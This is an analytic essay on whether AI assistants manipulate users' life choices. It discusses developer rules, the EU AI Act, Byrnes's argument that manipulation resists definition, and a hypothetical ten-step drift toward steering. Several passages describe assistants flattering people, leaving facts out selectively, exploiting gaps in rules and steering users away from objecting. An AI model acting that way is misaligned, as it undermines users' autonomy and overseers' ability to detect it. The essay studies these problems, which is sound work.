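The second problem is that understanding and wanting can be hard to tell apart. A member of the flood committee might say that Mara doesn't really understand what a flood does to a family until the thought of it moves her. If the assistant accepts that standard, helping her understand public work includes making her care about it more. The assistant could apply the same standard to the private life, but someone would have to decide how much each should move her.

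The rule is also too strict when people have settled what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A good friend would not be indifferent to what she does. Likewise, an assistant should want a gambler who has asked for help quitting to succeed. Indifference suits questions that the person has left open, so the assistant has to judge which questions those are. When it can't tell, asking is probably safer.

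### What developers and the EU forbid

Developers and legislators have written rules about manipulation. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and that it uses to train them. The constitution tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. It allows Claude to appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

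None of this requires harm, so it can apply to an open question with two good answers. Unfounded flattery is not an accurate appeal, and an assistant would presumably be uncomfortable telling Mara that it had left out the flooded neighbour on purpose. The open argument seems to be allowed. The rule of thumb is less useful against unintended steering, because an assistant unaware of its own bias has nothing to feel uncomfortable about. The constitution also notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have a much larger effect than one person doing the same. That concern fits the case of a million retirees, but a model that sees one conversation at a time can't measure its effect on all of them.

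OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The versions published in 2025 say that the assistant must never try to steer a user, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of its own agenda. The forms of steering they list include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. This rule, too, can be broken without harming the user. It describes the selection case almost exactly, and it may even cover the honest argument if the assistant makes it to lead the user toward a life it can serve better. Much depends on what counts as an agenda. A deliberate plan to sell subscriptions clearly does, but a slight tendency that the model picked up from users' ratings may not, even though it would steer Mara just as much.

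Both companies revise these documents, and nobody outside can hold them to the wording as a court could. The law is easier to enforce, but it covers less. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three further conditions hold. The system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must lead the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others. A companion rule covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

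*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discussed a draft of the law, suggested that the word "purposefully" need not imply humanlike planning. A systematic pattern of influencing people to bring about an outcome would be enough, but a chance occurrence would not. It also warned that covertness is a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation. According to the adopted Act's preamble, the company need not have intended to cause significant harm, and common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 similarly leave lawful persuasion outside the ban, and count physical, psychological, financial and economic harm.

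Steering Mara would probably not break this law. She knows the facts about both lives, so selection or flattery probably does not appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision. It is also hard to show that she took a decision she would not otherwise have taken, because she might have chosen the private life anyway. Harm would be the hardest to show, because she ends up content in a life she has good reason to want. Her twin's case would be only slightly stronger. The assistant would clearly have changed the twin's decision, but a pleasant retirement is not obviously a significant harm, even for someone who had firmly preferred public work.

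A lawyer could point to the harm to others, since the town loses a volunteer, but one empty seat on a committee is unlikely to count as significant. Two hundred thousand empty seats might, but the harm would be spread over many towns and would come from private conversations that all differ. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who has described a similar problem with personalised advertising. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would respond to an advert, and that test is hard to apply when a company shows each person a different one at the moment she is most likely to respond. The company may also be unable to recover what it showed to whom.

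## Whether the limits themselves have determinate content

People who want to limit an AI's influence, whether by law, training or philosophical argument, rely on ideas such as manipulation, autonomy and good reflection. Most of us apply these ideas confidently to brainwashing and honest advice, but much less confidently to the cases in between. If an AI can settle what Mara wants where her values leave a question open, it may also be able to settle what she regards as manipulation in those in-between cases.

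### The regress

Suppose Mara asks the assistant whether it manipulates her by describing one life more vividly than the other, a question she has never considered before. The assistant replies that good descriptions are vivid, and that it describes the games well because it knows them well. Both statements are true and Mara finds them reasonable, so from then on she doesn't count vividness as manipulation. By her own standard, the assistant did nothing wrong when it steered her with a vivid description.

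A designer could add a second limit that forbids the AI from manipulating people's views about what manipulation is. But an AI that influences what people understand "manipulation" to mean also influences what this second limit forbids, and a third limit would have the same weakness. Limits based on reflection and autonomy lead to similar regresses, because an assistant might help Mara decide which way of reflecting to trust, or how much advice a person can take and still be independent.

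In a hypothetical town, nearly everyone uses the same assistant. At first, residents expect it to describe both lives evenly and to say which one it can serve better. Its practice then changes in ten small steps.

1. It starts with whichever life the user mentions first.
2. It starts with the life it knows more about.
3. It spends longer on that life.
4. It mentions its own stake in the choice only if the user asks.
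5. It leaves out facts the user already knows.
6. It chooses which of those facts to leave out, so as not to upset her.
7. It recommends a life without waiting for her to ask.
8. It makes the recommendation when she is in a receptive mood.
9. It adds compliments, because users enjoy them.
10. It picks the life it can serve best and uses all these methods to lead her there.

Residents compare each practice with the one they are used to, so someone used to step 5 may see step 6 as tact. Suppose they accept any practice within a step and a half of the current one. They would reject a proposal to go straight to step 10 but accept ten proposals of one step each. The assistant would then comply with a rule that requires people's approval for every change. Developers could take the town through all ten steps without planning to, by trying small changes and keeping the ones that users rate highly.

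Armstrong argues in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* that filling gaps in our values is never value-free, and the same applies to a designer who tries to stop the drift by defining manipulation precisely. He asks whether the way we behave when drunk reveals our true values, and answers, "do you want it to?" People will probably decide this when sober, so their sober values will determine how much their drunk ones count. A definition of manipulation would require similar decisions, such as whether Mara's approval counts when she gives it late at night. One reader suggested that an AI could instead accommodate people's incoherence as it is. Armstrong replied that choosing how to do so amounts to choosing among their values, and that designers would have to specify any vagueness they wanted to keep.

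### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes studies how to make future AI systems safe if they learn and form motives much as human brains do. He would like to give such a system a concern for people's happiness and something like a person's pride in following norms and respecting others' wishes. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he worries that the first motive would weaken the second. An AI that wanted to fill the world with pleasure and also to follow society's norms might gradually shift the norms until they allowed it to do both. He therefore looked for a definition of manipulation exact enough that the AI could not shift it in the same way. He now guesses that no useful one exists.

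Byrnes begins with people's tendency to think of a person's will as a starting point with no earlier cause. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the pressing back to Bob's will without asking what made him want it. On this picture, manipulating someone means causing an action that traces back to your will instead of theirs. Byrnes adds that we call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" depending on whether we approve of it.

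Byrnes thinks this picture is false, because people's deepest desires have causes in their biology and surroundings. This matters more as an AI gets better at predicting people. Someone balancing a pile of rocks does not wonder whether to let the rocks decide for themselves, and he suspects that a very capable AI would come to see humans in a similar way. Suppose the assistant can predict which life Mara will choose after anything it might say, and also if it says nothing. Then no option stands out to it as the one where she decides for herself. If it learned from people who believed in uncaused choices to avoid manipulation, the idea of manipulation might have less and less effect on its plans.

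The last part of the argument is a search for a replacement.

| Proposal | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| Keep people's values as they would be if the AI did nothing | This discourages good counsel too |
| Move people only towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection | The result may not be well defined, and he does not know how to train an AI to want something so abstract |
| Let the AI learn to protect itself from manipulation, then extend that to people | An AI with a fixed goal only has to protect the goal, while people are still finding out what they want |
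| Protect agents, defined as things whose results are easier to predict than their actions | Someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips, who pursues them cleverly, still counts as an agent |
| Forbid the AI to aim at what people end up wanting | It could not explain anything difficult |
| Minimise the AI's impact on the world | Counsel and manipulation can both have a large impact |
| Preserve the ability to achieve various goals | This relies on the same picture of free choice |
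| Design incentives using game theory | Game theory usually takes people's goals as given |
| Learn which interactions people judge to be good | The AI could gradually shift those judgments |

The last proposal is close to what chatbot developers already do, and the objection to it is the regress. Byrnes declines to comment on language models, and several of his objections concern only what he could train a brain-like system to want. But the ten steps apply to any assistant whose standards come from people it also influences, however it is built.

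### Replies to Byrnes

The claim about free will seems to be the weakest part. One commenter on Byrnes's essay described deception without mentioning free will: an AI says false or partly true things, a person predictably forms wrong beliefs, and she acts on them in a way that serves the AI's preferences. Many philosophers' definitions of manipulation also refer only to ordinary causes, such as a hidden attempt to exploit a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these everyday cases from "global manipulation", in which someone reprograms most of a person's mind, for example by neurological engineering. People usually think global manipulation takes away free will, and some philosophers argue that living in a deterministic universe would be like suffering it. Flattering Mara is an everyday case, so an AI could stop believing in uncaused choice and still recognise flattery.

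Byrnes answered that he had discussed free will mainly to raise the possibility that no exact definition of manipulation exists. He says we can be sure that someone could in principle define a sock, but we shouldn't assume the same of manipulation. His conclusion then rests on the failure of the proposals in the table. That failure is some evidence for it, but there could still be a workable definition that nobody has thought of.

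Max Harms, whose proposal is the first in the table, replied that his proposal concerns people's basic values, not their plans. He said an AI could change his plan to go to a shop by telling him it was closed, but shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering, unless it needed to counteract some other pressure on him. Byrnes softened his criticism in response, though he still had no idea how to give a brain-like AI such a complicated goal.

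It is unclear what Harms's distinction implies for Mara. A vivid account of last year's flood might make her care more about her neighbours, or it might show her what her existing care means in practice. The distinction between values and plans is itself partly unsettled, and an assistant could help her settle it.

Jacob Cannell proposed that AI should increase people's power to achieve their goals, and Byrnes accused him of dismissing the problem of manipulation in a single sentence. Cannell replied that the sentence was about technical choices in how to define that power. But he agreed that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential, and said that any method of alignment must deal with this trade-off, as parents do. His reply corrects Byrnes's account of his view, but it also confirms that empowerment can't replace a definition of manipulation.

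John Wentworth gave a reason to expect that an exact concept exists. A general intelligence probably solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part working on one small problem could take over the others for its own purposes, the system would never finish anything complicated. So a capable AI must have some way to stop its parts manipulating one another, and perhaps people could use the same solution. Byrnes doubted that minds have such separate parts. For example, a man who has to dry a wool sweater before going out doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer, because he remembers throughout that he wants to look nice. Wentworth answered that people often do get caught up in a small goal and forget the larger one. Even if Wentworth is right, the parts of a mind serve a shared larger goal, which determines when one part is interfering with another. Mara and her assistant have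 no such goal for her open question.

Abram Demski suggested asking which of our future opinions we would now defer to. A novice can't predict a grandmaster's next move but would copy it, and we often defer to our own later opinions in the same way, though not if we expect to be drunk or addicted to heroin when we form them. Demski calls a change of opinion "legitimate" if we would defer to the result. Byrnes thought "legitimate" was a better word than "non-manipulative" for what people want from an AI, but not an exact definition, and Demski expects a full account to be as complicated as human values.

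### Careless assistants and optimising ones

The regress matters much less for a careless assistant than for an optimising one. A careless assistant steers people as a side effect, perhaps of a slight bias from training, regardless of where a rule is vague. An optimising assistant chooses whatever best serves its goal from everything the rule seems to allow, so if the most effective influence lies in a gap in the rule, it will use that gap.

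A limit with vague edges can still have clear cases. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but a million grains piled up are one. Similarly, flattering someone without basis to sell a subscription is manipulation on almost any account, and telling Mara when the flood committee meets is not. A careless assistant would avoid much of the harm by staying away from the clear cases of manipulation, even if nobody ever settled the unclear ones.

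The clear cases may be less common than they seem. One of Byrnes's commenters said that influence a person consents to is guidance, therapy or coaching. Another replied that a fair number of people consent to therapy or coaching and later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them.

Clear cases also give little protection against an optimising assistant. In a further exchange between two commenters, one proposed telling an AI not to do anything you would consider manipulation, and to report anything borderline. If it slightly preferred futures with pink ponies, it would have to report that it kept making them sound attractive, and you could tell it to stop. The other expected the AI to look for whatever produced the most ponies without triggering an objection, which might include steering you away from asking. You could then approve of every step, even though an outside observer would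 see severe manipulation.

They disagreed about what the AI would be trying to do. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulating people would have a reason to ask about unclear cases, while one that wanted only to pass a test would have a reason to exploit them. The first commenter accepted that it would be difficult to train an AI that wanted to avoid manipulation.

### Fixing the standards

People could write down today's standards and hold AI systems to them even if opinions change later. This would stop the town's drift, because if each practice has to be within a step and a half of the *original* one, the assistant can take the first step but not the second. It would also frustrate an optimising assistant that works by changing people's opinions about influence, because their new opinions would no longer affect the rule. Such an assistant could still look for gaps in the wording, and standards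 written today will not settle every question that new technology raises.

Fixing the standards of acceptable influence would also prevent people from correcting them. In the early 1960s, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, but by the late 1970s nearly all preferred to tell them. If someone had fixed the standards in 1960, doctors and any machines that advised patients might still be hiding the diagnosis. Many of the doctors who favoured silence would probably have rejected the later standard if they had seen it, just as the townspeople would have rejected step 10.

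A compromise would allow changes, but anyone proposing step 6 would have to compare it with the original practice as well as with step 5, and some of the people deciding would have to be people who didn't use the assistant. This would slow good reforms as well as bad ones.

Another proposal is that an AI should act only if a person's possible future selves approve on the whole, including the selves who would exist if it had acted differently. A commenter on Byrnes's essay described this idea and attributed it to researchers at the Alignment Research Center. Suppose an AI can show someone a series of experiences that change how much she cares about cats compared with dogs. The first moves her by 1/2, the next by 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and each could move her in either direction. Her possible selves are then spread evenly from −1 to +1 around her present view, so their average is her present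 view. The AI gains nothing by choosing the order of the experiences, because the selves who would have had them in other orders still count.

However, suppose one powerful experience moves her by 1 towards cats, and none favours dogs. If we give equal weight to the selves who have the experience and the selves who don't, the average moves by 1/2. If we give the first group only a tenth of the weight, it moves by 1/10. Someone must choose the weights, so this method is not value-free either. It does remove one advantage an optimising assistant would otherwise have, because the other selves would still count even if the assistant created a contented one. The commenter expected the method to fail for extremely intelligent systems unless people could hand the judging over to an AI they had good reason to trust.

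### Combining imperfect limits

No single limit has to be exact if several limits fail in different cases. One reader of Armstrong's essay recalled a legend that the ancient Sumerians made decisions sober, reconsidered them drunk, and acted only on those they still agreed with. Similarly, a baseline might reveal a large, slow change that isn't visible in any single conversation, and a rule against manipulation might prohibit a flattering remark even if it hardly influences anyone.

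Suppose each of three limits catches 90% of attempts at steering, and their failures are independent. The proportion that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one attempt in 1,000, which would be good protection against a careless assistant. An optimising assistant might privately try out 5,000 approaches before speaking. The chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

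so it would almost certainly find a way through. The failures may not be independent either. If all three limits depend on what users think acceptable, the drift in the town weakens them together.

It would therefore help to have a limit that doesn't depend on users' opinions. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested checking whether the outcome depends on who the person is. An AI trying to promote pink ponies will adapt its arguments until everyone wants ponies, even people who hate horses, whereas counsel should lead different people to different conclusions. If a million retirees with very different temperaments nearly all chose the private life, that would be a warning sign, whatever they thought of the assistant's methods. The test can mislead, because a good maths teacher also leads everyone to the same answer, and an optimising assistant could avoid suspicion by letting a few people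 choose differently.

By contrast, removing the assistant's stake in Mara's choice takes away its reason to try out 5,000 ways of steering her. This protects her even from a highly capable optimiser, provided the designers have found every goal her choice could serve. A careless assistant could still steer her by accident, but the other limits might catch that.

### Helping without a theory

Byrnes raises an objection to his own argument, which is that friends, teachers and doctors help people every day without an exact definition of manipulation. He says the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but he could still work at NASA and plan lunar trajectories. A mistaken picture may do no harm, and he can imagine an early AI that shared our picture of free will and did a great deal of good work with it.

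He is not reassured, because someone planning a trajectory would set the mistaken picture aside and use physics. An AI that was good at predicting people might likewise set aside the idea of manipulation when planning what to say to them. He adds that people who become skilled at influencing others mostly use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership. Dale Carnegie's guide, for example, uses the word "influence" rather than "manipulate" in its title, *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

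The success of human help also depends on circumstances that an assistant may not share. A friend is usually no better at predicting Mara than Mara is at predicting her friend. Mara has other friends who will disagree, and someone who manipulates people may get a reputation for it. The success of human helpers is therefore a reason to trust a careless assistant of modest ability, used alongside other advisers, but it is little evidence about an assistant that can predict Mara far better than anyone she knows.

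### Giving institutions the last word

An institution can settle a vague question without discovering a hidden answer. Nothing in human development distinguishes the eighteenth birthday, but a legislature can set the voting age at 18, and the way it reached that decision gives people reason to accept it. Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy and applies it to changes in values, which suggests a similar solution here. A court or regulator could decide whether step 6 is acceptable, give its reasons, and change its mind later. Neither the assistant nor the company that made it would then have the authority to settle borderline cases.

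This would work well against careless steering. A regulator could run tests, hear complaints and order a company to correct a bias that no user had noticed.

An optimising system could also try to influence the institution, since legislators, judges and voters may all use AI assistants. *Taking Stances, Contesting Commitments* (Fossen) quotes Max Weber's remark that every system of rule tries to cultivate belief in its own legitimacy. An assistant that talked to most voters could cultivate belief in the legitimacy of whichever regulator suited its maker. This influence might be hard to detect. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a form of power that is difficult to distinguish from persuasion, so an inquiry into whether voters had been manipulated would have to rely on the disputed concept of manipulation. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* (Brinkmann,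 2023) argues that people can't always know whether an exercise of power is legitimate, because injustice can undermine legitimacy and can be hard to detect.

The regress therefore applies to institutions too, but they have defences that Mara lacks when she talks to her assistant alone. Opposing parties look for faults in each other's arguments, courts keep records, and judges generally may not discuss a case privately with one side. To get step 10 accepted, an optimising system would have to persuade many people with conflicting interests, partly in public and over several years. That would be much harder than persuading Mara, unless most of those people were taking advice from the same system.
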